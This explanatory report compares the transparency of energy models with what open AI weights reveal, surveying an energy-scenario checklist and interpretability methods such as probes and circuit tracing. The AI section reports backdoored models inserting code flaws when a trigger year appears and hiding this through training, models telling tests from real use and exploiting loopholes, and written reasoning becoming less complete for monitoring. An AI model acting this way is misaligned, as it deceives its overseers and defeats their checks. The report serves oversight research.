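In *Model-based policymaking or policy-based modelling?*, Süsser, Ceglarz and colleagues (2021) studied how governments used models in the EU, Germany, Greece, Poland and Sweden. They drew on policy documents and 32 interviews: 11 with policymakers, 12 with modellers, 5 with campaign groups and 4 with the energy industry. They found that policymakers often influenced the questions, data and assumptions, and sometimes used models to justify decisions they had already made. A Polish modeller said that the energy ministry generally dictated the assumptions about coal's share of energy. If the modellers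 had published their code and data, outsiders could have seen the figure for coal, but not that the ministry had chosen it.

The same study also found evidence in favour of openness. A Greek policymaker said that using open source models made people more willing to accept the results of studies on closing the country's coal plants. People can accept results they do not understand, but the researchers concluded that open code and data would make models more legitimate, and their institute in Potsdam, IASS, called open models "essential" for protecting the credibility of modelling.

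A companion study, *Better suited or just more complex?* (Süsser, Gaschnig and colleagues, 2022), examined whether modellers were making the improvements that users wanted. It combined a literature review with 32 interviews and an online survey of people in research, government, campaign groups and industry. Users' needs and modellers' plans largely matched, but they differed on social and political factors, the trade-off between complexity and understandability, and how modellers should communicate results. An IASS news item on the study gives an example much like the invented region: results are not very useful if a lack of acceptance means that nobody can build the wind farms. The survey was probably small, since a chart that IASS published from the project's survey in August 2020 shows 29 answers to one question.

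Together, these studies are reasonable evidence that users want simpler models, clearer communication and more attention to social factors. They are weaker evidence that open code fails to give users understanding, because none of them tested what people could learn from an open model. Süsser, Wiese and Pfenninger are all co-authors of the chapter by Lombardi and colleagues, so their agreement counts for less than if they had worked separately. The checklist group and Bistline and colleagues, who were outside that circle, reached similar conclusions, but they relied on argument.

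### Can specialists read the code for everyone else?

The best reply is that most people do not need to understand a model themselves. Few patients read drug trial data. They rely on regulators and independent scientists, who need the data to do their job. On this view, open code and data are enough if some capable people examine them and report what they find.

The DICE example supports this reply. When outsiders reworked Nordhaus's model, governments and journalists could learn how much its conclusions depended on his choices without examining the model themselves. The checklist group also wrote that if non-experts cannot understand a study's results, experts must at least be able to retrace the work fully and explain it to everyone else, which is why the group wrote its checklist for experts. The reply also shows that "open code is not enough" can be too strict a standard if it means that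 every citizen should be able to follow every model.

Checking a model through its open code and data takes time that specialists often do not have. Bistline and colleagues point out that even knowledgeable, motivated users in government or industry cannot spend much time learning new models. They also note that Nordhaus published extensive documentation with his models, covering the philosophically contentious assumptions. The specialists who tested DICE, one of those models, therefore had much more to work with than code and data.

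Specialists may also share the original modellers' blind spots. Lombardi and colleagues warn of "cognitive monopolies", in which a professional network shares one view of the energy system and rarely encounters a different one. A second team of economists might check every number in the invented region's model and still not think of the valleys, because they too were trained to look for the lowest cost. A resident who took part in the last protest would think of them immediately, although she could not read the code. Lombardi and colleagues therefore want modellers to involve a broad range of people in choosing the questions and assumptions, not only to consult them about results.

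Specialists can also disagree. In the late 2000s, two German ministries were arguing over how fast to cut payments for solar power, and each commissioned studies. The environment ministry's modellers found that renewable electricity had lowered prices on the power exchange in 2006, and that the savings outweighed the extra cost. The economics ministry's experts objected that this analysis treated the country's set of power plants as fixed. According to Süsser and colleagues, a policymaker said years later that the dispute had never really been resolved, and scientific results played little part in the final negotiations. Ministers had plenty of specialists to read the models for them. To choose between the specialists' conclusions, they would have needed to know what the disagreement was about, how much it changed the answer, and whether it was over facts or over what Germany should pay for.

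## What does the energy transparency checklist ask for, and has it worked?

The checklist sets out 20 kinds of information that an energy scenario study should include. Cao, Cebulla and colleagues (2016) wrote it, in *Raising awareness in model-based energy scenario studies*, because many studies did not include enough information for even experts to judge them. In the few published trials, the checklist's criteria were fairly good at finding gaps in a study. But there is little sign that many modellers have adopted it, and none of the trials looked at whether it helps policymakers.

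### What the 20 criteria ask

The criteria fall into six groups, which roughly follow the steps of a study. The invented region is a useful test case. Its consultants recommended imports because they were slightly cheaper than local supply, and never considered whether residents would block the new power lines.

The group on general information has three criteria. Authors should say who they are and where they work, who paid for the study and what it was for, and what its key terms mean. Readers would want to know if a grid company had paid the region's consultants, because the recommended plan needs new lines. Definitions matter because modellers from different fields use the same words differently. "Demand", for example, can mean the energy people buy or the useful heat and light they get from it.

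Two criteria cover empirical data, meaning measurements and statistics about the past. Authors should give their sources and say whether they changed the data before using them. Cao and colleagues give the example of a model that needs each district's energy demand when the statistics cover only the whole country, so the modellers have to divide up the national figure.

The assumptions group has four criteria:

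- Authors should identify the main uncertain factors, such as the future oil price or how people will live.
- They should say how they dealt with each one. They might have tried a range of values or picked a single number, and the number might come from a literature review, a workshop or their own guess. Cao and colleagues think that even admitting to an arbitrary choice makes a study more transparent.
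- They should describe the storyline, which is the narrative that ties the assumptions together into one possible future, and any normative assumptions in it.
- They should state the assumptions behind any changes to the data. If modellers divide national demand among districts by population density, they assume that energy use follows population, which would be badly wrong for a thinly populated district with a steelworks. Cao and colleagues say that authors rarely document assumptions like this because they seem irrelevant to the main question.

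The largest group has six criteria and covers the model exercise. A fact sheet gives the type of model, the area and years it covers, the length of its time steps, the sectors it includes and how it treats uncertainty. Authors should also describe the model's strengths and weaknesses for the question at hand, provide full documentation, say where readers can find the numerical outputs, and explain how they tested the model, for example with a plausibility check or a comparison with the energy system's past behaviour.

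The remaining criterion in this group, model interaction, asks what goes into and comes out of each model. Suppose one model uses population to estimate power demand, and a second uses that demand to estimate the cost of generating power. Cao and colleagues suggest showing this in a flow chart or a table:

| Quantity | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Population | In | |
| Power demand | Out | In |
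| Cost of generating power | | Out |

With such a table, a reader can trace which inputs could have affected a result and check whether the authors' assumptions had determined that result before anyone ran the model.

Three criteria cover results. Authors should say whether they altered the model's outputs before presenting them, for example by adding up regional figures. They should also report a sensitivity analysis, which varies the inputs to see how much the results change, and a robustness analysis, which compares the results with those of other models. The comparison might catch mistakes that a sensitivity analysis cannot, provided the other models do not share them.

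The last two criteria concern conclusions and recommendations. Authors should explain how they got from the results to their advice, including any value judgements they added. They should also say how reliable the results are, given the uncertainties. Cao and colleagues distinguish between saying that a country *will* meet its climate goals, that it *could*, and that it has a 20% chance. They think studies exploring possible futures can rarely justify a probability, because nobody can predict the future well enough.

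Only one question in the checklist asks whether readers can get the source code. The rest ask for explanations, most of which the owner of a closed model could also give. Cao and colleagues present the checklist as a minimum for authors who cannot open their models, and as an addition to open source for those who can.

The checklist would have improved the consultants' report. They would have had to explain why the region should want the cheapest plan, and a sensitivity analysis would have shown how little the import price had to rise to change their advice. But they could have answered every question honestly without mentioning the power lines, because no question is directly about what the authors left out. The closest are about the model's weaknesses and how its simplifications and boundaries affect the results. The consultants might have thought of the lines when answering these, but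 they might equally have written about the length of the time steps instead.

### The short and full versions

The short version of the checklist is a spreadsheet with the 20 criteria in one column and space for page numbers in the other. Authors enter the pages where their study deals with each criterion and attach the sheet, without having to restructure the study. Cebulla (2015), in *Energy Scenarios Studies*, described an early draft as a second table of contents and stressed that it was not advice on what a study should include.

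The full version is a manual that breaks the 20 criteria into 45 questions. It gives made-up sample answers and, for nearly every criterion, cites a published study as an example. Some of these examples meet their criterion only in part. For data sources, Cao and colleagues chose a 2014 International Energy Agency report with downloadable data, but they noted that the transport file did not include sources for the historical figures. For definitions, they chose a study that had a list of acronyms but no glossary.

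Cao and colleagues kept the short version simple so that authors would use it. As a result, it shows where a topic comes up, but not how well the authors dealt with it. The consultants could write "page 14" next to "uncertain factors" even if page 14 had only one sentence stating that prices are uncertain. An expert would turn to page 14 and notice, but a minister might see 20 page numbers and assume that the study was thorough.

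### How the group built it

The five researchers, all PhD students, began with a workshop in February 2014. Members of their research school had each answered a set of questions about two published studies, one by Greenpeace and one by the European Commission. These participants both wrote and used such studies, and the researchers drew their first list of criteria from the answers.

The group turned the list into a checklist, added questions that experts often ask, and discussed it with three German postdoctoral researchers. One worked on energy models and two on assessing scenarios and giving scientific advice to policymakers. In April 2015 the group took a revised draft to the second workshop of the Open Energy Modelling Initiative, where 35 researchers from European institutions gave feedback. Finally, the group added the examples from published studies and interviewed two more postdoctoral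 researchers, a social scientist and an energy modeller.

This was a sensible way to find out what modellers want to know about each other's work, but the group consulted only researchers. One of the workshop questions was about how the public and the media received a study, and whether they oversimplified its findings. Of all the questions, this one dealt most directly with whether non-experts had understood the study. None of the 20 criteria covers it, perhaps because authors cannot know the answer when they publish.

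### Limits that the authors admit

Because the checklist is for experts, Cao and colleagues expected non-experts to get only some benefit from it, such as a first look at a study's main assumptions. They thought that serving non-experts properly would take a different approach. They suggested surveying politicians and the public to find out what those groups need, and writing a guide that lists the questions a non-expert should ask. It might also have to explain basics such as what a solver does. (A solver is the software that searches for the cheapest plan.)

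They also say that the checklist is meant to help readers judge a study's quality for themselves, not to measure it. A study could have clear answers to all 45 questions and still use bad data, although the answers should make the bad data easier to spot.

Authors fill in the checklist about their own work and judge how far they meet each criterion. Cao and colleagues accept that this creates a potential conflict of interest, and rely on good scientific conduct to prevent problems. That seems optimistic for studies that a ministry or an energy company has paid for, where the authors may have reasons to be vague. Cao and colleagues also acknowledge that they consulted few people, mostly modellers, and that showing them a draft may have narrowed the range of ideas they offered.

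### Trials of the checklist

In *Transparency, reproducibility, and quality of energy system analyses*, Hülk, Müller and colleagues (2018) applied the checklist to a study of heat and electricity supply in a German region. The study came from the Reiner Lemoine Institut, a German energy research institute. They sorted the checklist's 45 questions into three categories and judged how many the study and its supporting material answered satisfactorily.

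They report that the study met 93% of the transparency criteria, but also that it answered only 31 of the 45 questions, or 69%. The two figures are consistent because the 93% covers only one of the three categories. If each question belongs to a single category, only one set of whole numbers fits all the published percentages:

| Category | Questions answered | Questions in total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
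| Transparency | 14 | 15 | 93% |
| Reproducibility | 8 | 11 | 73% |
| Quality | 9 | 19 | 47% |
| All | 31 | 45 | 69% |

Of the 14 unanswered questions, 10 were about quality. Hülk and colleagues mention assumptions, uncertainties and validation among the gaps. Answering some of these questions takes more than good reporting, because a team must do a sensitivity analysis before it can describe one. The checklist can therefore show authors which work they have skipped, even if it doesn't measure quality.

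Standard fact sheets on the Open Energy Platform, a website where modellers describe their models and scenarios, contained answers to about half (53%) of the questions. Hülk and colleagues thought that better fact sheets and a log of each scenario could fill the gaps, which would save modellers from answering the same questions for every study. However, the trial covered only one study, and the researchers were judging their own modelling work. They tested whether the answers existed, not whether anyone else could understand them.

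In *How to assess the quality and transparency of energy scenarios*, Junne, Xiao and colleagues (2019) examined three influential studies by others: a climate protection scenario for Germany, the European Commission's reference scenario for the EU, and the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook*. They assessed each on 22 points, mainly adapted from the checklist, using only the published reports and their supplements, the same material a reader with no inside contacts would have had.

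They found that the studies often presented their results well enough to inform decision-makers, and that all three clearly set out their assumptions about population and economic growth. The studies did worse at explaining how their models exchanged data, why the authors had chosen those methods, and the methods' strengths and weaknesses. The German study used three separate models for electricity, covering trade with other countries, the building of power plants and their hourly operation. If readers cannot see what data such models exchange, they cannot tell which model a result comes from.

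Some of the gaps mattered for policy. The EU scenarios ignored Germany's target of getting 30% of its primary energy from renewable sources by 2030, and Junne and colleagues could not tell whether this was deliberate. A German official would need to know, because the omission could be a warning that the modellers thought the target was unrealistic, or an oversight that makes the German figures much less useful.

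The EU study also shows that a closed model can be well documented. It used PRIMES, the same proprietary model behind the EU's 2050 roadmap. Junne and colleagues found comprehensive documentation of PRIMES online, though they still needed extra effort to work out how the EU study's models fitted together. By contrast, the German study described its models briefly and cited nothing more detailed.

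Junne and colleagues warn against generalising from three studies. They were also modellers, so when they judged the results clear enough for decision-makers, they were guessing as experts what other people would understand. One of them, Thomas Pregger, had helped write the questions for the 2014 workshop, so they were not completely independent of the checklist.

A more recent trial had more reviewers but used a different tool. In *Standardizing case study descriptions for multi-energy systems and networks modeling*, Vallee, Schischke and colleagues (2026) used a standard template to describe ten case studies of local energy systems. They reviewed each other's descriptions with their own checklist, producing 24 reviews. Reviewers scored each item from 0 (missing) to 3 (clear, complete and ready for replication).

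For general information about a case study, 64% of ratings were 3s, compared with only 33% for data and for assumptions. Some reviewers noted that the template had no suitable place for the assumptions, and many assumptions were embedded in software, which made them hard to describe. The researchers had volunteered to document their work and knew that colleagues would check it, so ordinary studies are probably documented less well.

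All three trials found gaps in similar places. Modellers are good at saying who they are, what area they cover and what they found, but worse at explaining their assumptions, where their data came from or how the parts of a study fit together. Readers need these explanations to tell what would change the advice, and usually cannot guess them. This supports Cao and colleagues' choice of questions, but it also suggests that a question on a form will not necessarily get a good answer.

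### A statement of assumptions and deficiencies

Lombardi and colleagues want modellers to publish a statement with every model or study that is shorter and more selective than the checklist. It would list the assumptions that most influence the results, especially the normative ones, and explain how the main deficiencies limit the questions the results can answer. It would also name important factors the modellers left out, which the checklist does not directly ask for.

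For the invented region, it might read:

> This model calculates the cheapest electricity supply without accounting for local jobs or energy independence. Its results favour imports only while they cost less than €50 per MWh. It assumes that the region can build new power lines and leaves out public resistance. If residents blocked the lines, relying on imports could cost far more than local supply.

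A minister could read this in under a minute and know what to ask next. With the short checklist, she would have to look up several pages and work out which mattered.

Lombardi and colleagues expect three benefits. Modellers would have to think systematically about their work's weaknesses, readers would see what the results are good for, and admitting limitations would become normal. Some papers already have a limitations section, but Lombardi and colleagues want something more structured and prominent. If only a few modellers published such statements, their work might look worse than their rivals', which is a good reason to make the statements standard.

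The statement's weakness is that modellers decide which assumptions matter most, and they cannot list an omission they have not noticed. A checklist at least makes authors go through the same topics every time. The two would work well together, with the statement at the front of a study for everyone and the checklist at the back for experts. Lombardi and colleagues present the statement as a proposal and report no trial of it.

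### The UK's levels of transparency

The UK Energy Research Centre (UKERC), an academic research body, took another approach, which was to grade models. UKERC's *Energy models and transparency* (2020) defines three levels:

| Level | What the modellers provide |
|---|---|
| Open description | A concise summary of the method, outline documentation, and links to outputs and uses of the model |
| Open access | All of the above, plus full documentation, datasets, and a user group that shares access and responsibility for developing the model |
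| Open source | A fully transparent model that anyone can download and use |

UKERC set the lowest level within reach of consulting firms and companies, which do much of the UK's energy modelling and often depend on keeping their models private. It hoped all models used for policy would reach open description and then open access, but it did not set open source as a goal for all of them. It also admitted that modellers never have enough time to test and document their models, because funders want to pay for exciting results and writing documentation does not lead to promotion.

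The levels are easy to understand, and a ministry could specify one in a contract. But they mostly measure how much of a model is available, and a higher level might not help a non-expert. A minister would probably get more from the concise summary required at the lowest level than from the source code required at the highest. The levels also apply to models rather than to individual studies, so they don't measure whether a study used a model well.

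UKERC separately lists what it thinks decision-makers want to know about a model, including who built and paid for it, how it works, what it covers, what goes into it, and what insights and impact it has produced. UKERC's list shares much with the checklist but does not include value judgements or how the results led to the advice.

### Has anyone adopted it?

There is little evidence that modellers use the checklist. Hülk and colleagues applied it to their own work, and Junne and colleagues adapted it to review other people's. Both teams were based in Germany, as was the team that wrote the checklist. Climate Dialogue (2018), a technical note on transparent modelling, cites the 2016 paper as one sign of growing interest in openness, but a citation doesn't show that anyone filled in the checklist. Some modellers may have attached it to their studies without anyone counting them.

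Researchers have also kept producing new tools. *Improving energy research practices* (2021) recommends a separate set of tools for energy research as a whole, with similar aims. Vallee and colleagues compared five ways of describing a case study, including the Open Energy Platform's fact sheets but not the 2016 checklist, and said none had been widely adopted. Authors in their trial said filling in the template took a lot of time when they had project and publication deadlines to meet. The short checklist avoids this problem only because it asks for much less.

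Meanwhile, many published studies still omit basic facts. Ruiz Manuel, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Optimising for the long game*, reviewed 308 peer-reviewed studies that each used one model to plan a national or larger energy system over many years. They recorded how often a reader could not determine a basic feature of the model:

| Feature | Studies where it was unclear |
|---|---|
| First year covered | 3% |
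| Number of regions in the model | 15% |
| Type of mathematics used | 15% |
| How far ahead the model can see when it chooses investments | 15% |
| Whether building more of a technology makes it cheaper | 18% |
| Number of time steps | 28% |

Several of these features belong on the checklist's fact sheet, and authors could state each one in a few words. They can greatly affect a model's results. A model given every future price will produce a different plan from one run a few years at a time, and a model with too few time steps can misjudge how much wind and solar power is useful. Ruiz Manuel and colleagues could compare the level of detail in only 181 of the 308 studies because the rest gave too little information. Some studies referred readers to documents that were no longer online.

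These figures show that voluntary tools have not made basic reporting universal, but they cannot show whether the checklist made a difference. The studies go back to the 1990s, and Ruiz Manuel and colleagues did not compare reporting before and after 2016 or record who had used a checklist. A journal or ministry could probably do more than voluntary tools have by refusing to accept studies without a completed fact sheet.

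None of the trials tested whether a completed checklist improved policymakers' understanding, so they provide no direct evidence that the checklist makes results comprehensible. Hülk and colleagues counted answers, Junne and colleagues judged documents, and Vallee and colleagues asked modellers to rate each other's descriptions.

A test would not be hard to run. Researchers could give three groups of officials the same energy study, adding a completed checklist for the second group and a one-page statement of assumptions and deficiencies for the third. They could then ask all the officials which assumption would reverse the advice if it were wrong, which parts of the advice rest on value judgements, and whether the main scenario is a forecast. The one-page statement may well help officials more than the checklist, since Cao and colleagues designed the checklist for other modellers.

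## What can be understood about an AI model from its weights?

A person who downloads an open energy model can read what is in it, even if this takes months. An AI model's weights are easier to experiment on, since anyone with enough computing power can run an open-weight model, look at its internal activity and change it without the developer's permission. But nobody can read the weights as a modeller reads an equation, and researchers can explain only a small part of how they produce the model's behaviour.

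### What the weights let people do

Someone who uses an AI model through an online service sends it text and gets text back. The company running the service can change the model, filter its answers or refuse the user altogether. A person who has the weights can do four more things:

- She can run a fixed version in private. A regulator could keep a copy, repeat a test a year later and know that the model had not changed. It could also use confidential material, such as real benefit claims, without sending it to the developer.
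- She can record the model's internal activity. As a model processes text, each layer of calculations produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The weights stay the same from one text to the next, but the activations change.
- She can alter parts of the model and watch the effect, for example by setting a weight to zero or changing an activation halfway through a calculation.
- She can retrain it. If a developer claims to have removed dangerous knowledge, a regulator could train the model a little further and see whether the knowledge comes back.

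In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) say the benefits of publishing weights include outside audits, more realistic simulated attacks and interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its weights and internal activity. They acknowledge that the largest models take a lot of computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune. Some of the researchers work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its own models' weights and so has an interest in the subject.

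DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from 2026, has 1.6 trillion weights. Even if every weight were stored in four bits, a very compact format that DeepSeek uses for part of the model, the files would fill 800 gigabytes. A government department could afford the machines to run the model, but most journalists and campaign groups could not.

A regulator who studies a fixed copy of a model also learns only about that copy. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the new data are harmless and nobody intends to weaken them. If a hospital has fine-tuned a model on its own records, the regulator needs the hospital's weights as well as the ones the developer published.

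### Why a weight is not like an energy model's parameter

The wind price in the town's energy model had a name and a unit. An AI model's weights appear in formulas more like this invented one:

h = 0.31a − 1.27b + 0.08c

An analyst can see that the model multiplies b by −1.27. But a, b and c are results of earlier formulas, each of which may have thousands of terms, and h is an input to thousands of later formulas. No document explains what b stands for, because nobody chose a meaning for it.

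There are also a great many weights. DeepSeek (2026) confirms the figure of 1.6 trillion in its own technical report on V4 Pro. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so someone who looked at one weight every second would need:

1,600,000 million ÷ 31.6 million ≈ 50,700 years

V4 Pro uses only 49 billion of its weights for any one word or piece of a word, but reading those at one per second would take about 1,550 years.

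An energy model with hourly electricity demand for 30 regions has 262,800 demand figures for a single year. People can understand these figures without reading each one, because the phrase "hourly electricity demand in megawatts" explains them all. No such phrase is known for an AI model's weights, and this is a bigger obstacle to understanding them than how many there are.

### How researchers look for meaning

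Because individual weights mean little, most interpretability research focuses on activations instead. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the methods in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and ask whether they make AI models safer.

#### Probes

A probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to a model's activations to find out whether they contain a particular piece of information. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model internally distinguishes medical questions from others. She runs a thousand medical questions and a thousand other questions through it, and records the activations at one layer. She then looks for values of w and b that make

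score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

high for the medical questions and low for the rest, where a₁, a₂ and so on are the activations. Finally, she tries the formula on questions she had set aside.

A probe can sometimes detect what ordinary testing misses. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023, but to insert security flaws when it said 2024. Tests that used only 2023 prompts would have shown nothing wrong. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and one kind of training often taught the models to hide it better. In follow-up work, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues used probes to predict from the models' activations whether the hidden trigger was active. Given one case with the trigger and one without, the probes scored the triggered case higher more than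 99% of the time.

This is a strong result, but researchers had planted the behaviour. An inspector looking at a newly released model would not know what to look for, or whether there was anything to find.

A successful probe also shows only that the activations contain some information, which the model may not use. To check, researchers change the activations. Barez and colleagues give the example of a medical chatbot that tells a patient who has fainted to go to hospital, then backs down when the patient says it was probably just stress. A researcher can record the activations for pairs of texts, one repeating sound advice and one retracting it, and calculate the average difference. She then adds this difference, called a steering vector, to the activations while the chatbot writes. If the chatbot backs down less often, she has found something that influences this behaviour.

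This is the nearest equivalent to changing the discount rate in an energy model and running it again. But the energy modeller already knows where the discount rate is and what it means, while the AI researcher has to construct the steering vector herself. Barez and colleagues add that steering vectors often work less well on related tasks than on the original one.

#### Learned features

Researchers need to choose what a probe should look for. They developed learned features partly to find things they had not thought of.

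A single activation is hard to interpret because it often responds to several unrelated things. Suppose a model has only two activations, and medical text produces (3, 0), legal text produces (−1.5, 2.6) and recipes produce (−1.5, −2.6). Neither number stands for law by itself, because the model represents each topic as a direction, which lets it fit three topics into two numbers.

To find such directions in a real model, researchers train a second, simpler network called a sparse autoencoder. It describes each list of activations as a mixture of features, which are directions from a long list that it learns during training:

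activations ≈ s₁ × feature 1 + s₂ × feature 2 + …

Training adjusts the features so that the mixture comes close to the original activations while most of the strengths (s₁, s₂ and so on) are zero. A person, or more often another language model, then reads the texts that strongly activate a feature and labels it, for example, as "chemicals used in explosives". Researchers have extracted millions of features this way.

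Because the labels are easy to read, it is easy to trust them too much. Barez and colleagues warn that a feature with a sensible label can play no part in what the model does next. The autoencoder may also reproduce the activations in a different way from the model, so a researcher could find features that the original model does not have.

#### Circuits

A circuit is a group of a model's parts that together perform a task. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, finds the strongest evidence for circuits in narrow tasks. One is completing a sentence such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a bag to", where the natural next word is "Anna". In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, researchers identified parts that detect the repeated name, parts that suppress it and parts that copy the other name to the output.

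More recently, Anthropic developed a method called circuit tracing, which maps what led to a particular output. As *WASD* (2026) explains, researchers first build a replacement model that approximates the original but has more interpretable parts. They run a prompt through it, and software draws a graph that starts at the words of the prompt, passes through the active features and ends at the possible next words. A number on each link shows how much one item contributed to the next. Researchers can then suppress a feature in the original model and see whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

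Anyone can view such graphs for selected models on Neuronpedia, a public website. But according to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), the method used to make them holds attention fixed. Attention determines which earlier words each calculation draws on, so a graph can show what the model did with those words but not why it drew on them.

The method also needs a lot of computing power. Barez and colleagues note that training the replacement parts for a model with 9 billion weights can take thousands of hours of computing on specialised chips. DeepSeek V4 Pro has almost 180 times as many weights. It is also a "mixture of experts", which means it contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only some of them for each word. If a researcher changes an activation in such a model, the model may switch to different experts later in the calculation.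 She then can't easily tell whether her change affected the answer directly or only by causing the switch.

### An attempt to explain single weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested directly whether anyone could say what a single weight is for. They took a sample of weights from each of four small models and put every weight through the same steps:

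1. They set the weight to zero, ran the model on a body of text and recorded where its predictions changed most.
2. They gave those passages to a language model, which wrote up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters. A rule might be "the word comes straight after an opening quotation mark".
3. They tested each rule by removing the weight everywhere except where the rule said it mattered. If the rule was right, the model should work almost normally. They also did the reverse, keeping the weight only where the rule said it did not matter.
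4. They kept the best rule and tried it on fresh text.

They measured success by how much of the weight's effect came back:

recovery = 1 − (extra error that remains ÷ extra error when the weight is gone everywhere)

Suppose removing a weight completely adds 8 units to the model's prediction error. If the researchers keep the weight only where the rule applies, 1 unit of extra error remains, so recovery is 1 − 1/8, or 0.875. If they keep it only where the rule does not apply, 6.4 units remain, and recovery is 0.2. A rule passed if recovery was at least 0.75 in the first case and at most 0.25 in the second. It also had to apply to no more than half of the text, because a rule that covered all of it would recover the full effect without explaining anything.

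Two of the models were ordinary ones. Pythia-70m, from EleutherAI's open Pythia family, has about 70 million weights, and the other was a small model trained on simple stories. The remaining two were "sparse" models, in which training had forced about 98% or 99% of the weights to zero. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim counted only the weights that were not zero:

| Model | Rule worked on the text used to write it | Rule worked on separate text | Rule worked reliably across ten further samples |
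|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on computer code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, trained on stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The method found no reliable rule for 99.6% of the weights sampled from Pythia-70m, even though that model is more than 20,000 times smaller than DeepSeek V4 Pro. Even for the other 0.4%, the rule describes when a weight matters but not what it contributes.

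The experiment counted weights and did not measure how much of Pythia's behaviour the rules explained, so it does not show that 99.6% of that behaviour is a mystery. Many weights have so little effect that there may be little to describe. Others may work only in combination, in which case it would be better to study features or circuits. The result is good evidence against reading an ordinary model weight by weight, but weaker evidence about interpretability research in general.

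The fall from 12% to 0.4% may be the more useful finding for a regulator. About one weight in eight had a rule that fitted the text it came from, but almost none of those rules held up reliably on other text. Officials who receive a plausible account of what part of a model does should therefore ask whether anyone has tested that account on new data.

The sparse models did much better, especially for the weights with the largest effects. About a quarter of those weights had a reliable rule. So how a developer trains a model can affect how much of it others can understand. Pfenninger hoped for something similar in energy modelling, where models built from documented blocks would be easier to follow. But the sparse AI models were small, and Barez and colleagues observe that the AI systems in use still have conventional designs that nobody built to be interpretable. Publishing the weights of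 such a system does not make its design more interpretable.

### What a regulator could learn today

The most practical use of these methods is probably to flag conversations for review. A regulator worried about a specific problem, such as a chatbot that contradicts its own earlier advice to agree with a patient, can fit a probe for that problem and check the high-scoring conversations by hand. The probe will miss some cases and flag some conversations that don't have the problem, but the manual check can catch these false alarms.

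The weights can also help a regulator check whether a developer has removed dangerous knowledge from a model. Barez and colleagues explain that many methods for making a model "unlearn" something only suppress it, and that the knowledge can return with further training. If a developer shows that its model no longer answers questions about making a toxin, a regulator with the weights could measure how much retraining brings the answers back. That is a better guide to what a determined criminal could do than the developer's demonstration.

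These methods can't yet show that a dangerous behaviour is absent. Barez and colleagues write that current methods "explain only a fraction of model behaviour". If researchers examine 30% of a model's calculations and find nothing that looks like deception, there may still be deception in the other 70%. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers report exactly what they covered, for example that they found no circuit for deception among the 10% of the model's parts and links with the most measured influence. A minister would learn much more from that sentence than from "the model is not deceptive". Such a report is similar to the statement of assumptions and deficiencies that Lombardi and colleagues proposed for energy models.

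Even a careful explanation of how a model works may later prove incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe three studies of small neural networks that had learned operations from group theory, a branch of mathematics. The first, in 2023, proposed an account of how the networks did this. The second, in 2024, argued that this account was incomplete and offered another. The third, in 2025, found both incomplete. If specialists needed three attempts to explain small networks doing well-defined mathematics, a regulator should treat an explanation of how a frontier model reaches its decisions as provisional.

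Looking inside a model may not always add much to testing it from outside, either. Barez and colleagues cite recent work in which AI agents investigating other AI models gained no clear advantage from tools for interpreting activations. They also note that researchers have hardly tested the common assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer. They still expect such analysis to be needed in the short term, because it can find faults that ordinary tests miss.

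Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and officials could read that much more easily than they could trace circuits. However, the UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, reported in December that this written reasoning is becoming a less complete guide to what models do, partly because they can solve harder problems without writing out the steps. Some researchers are trying to use circuits to check the written reasoning, though such checks depend on the same incomplete graphs. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026), for instance, applies circuit tracing to selected parts of a model's written reasoning to look for mismatches with its internal calculations.

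### Models people can read and models people can test

Anyone who has an AI model's weights can test part of its behaviour today, but nobody can read the weights the way an expert can read an energy model's equations. The expert still cannot validate the whole energy model.

DeCarolis and colleagues' conditions for validating a model help explain the difference. An energy model of 2050 fails most of them. Validating a downloaded AI model means checking the model's own behaviour, which people can observe as often as they like. The copy stays the same until someone changes it, and testers can generate as much data as they can pay for.

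They can even say how much a test proves. Suppose a benefits office wants an AI model to sort letters, and tries it on 3,000 randomly chosen letters without a single error. If the true error rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of a perfect score would be

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

or about 5%. The office can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. If it gets a million letters a year, that could still mean up to 1,000 mistakes, but the office at least knows roughly what it is accepting. No energy modeller can make a similar calculation about a plan for 2050.

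The calculation works only if future letters resemble the ones in the test. Hubinger's models would have written secure code for any number of prompts that gave the year as 2023, and those results would not have shown how they would respond when the year was 2024. Published tests can also end up in a model's training data, and Barez and colleagues cite evidence that even one copy there can inflate the model's score. Bengio and colleagues found that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes a "lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation". Governments have still learned useful things from testing open-weight models.

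#### Why the energy lesson might apply more strongly

Energy researchers concluded that open code and data were not enough, even though experts could read every line. Experts can't read an AI model's weights this way, so publishing them doesn't make the model comprehensible to experts or give ministers the simpler understanding they need.

This also limits what a good summary can do. If the town's consultants had told the councillor why wind was in the plan, another modeller could have checked the explanation by removing the emissions cap. If an AI model advises a benefits office to reject a claim, it can generate an equally clear reason, but nobody can look up the corresponding line in the weights to check whether that reason produced the advice.

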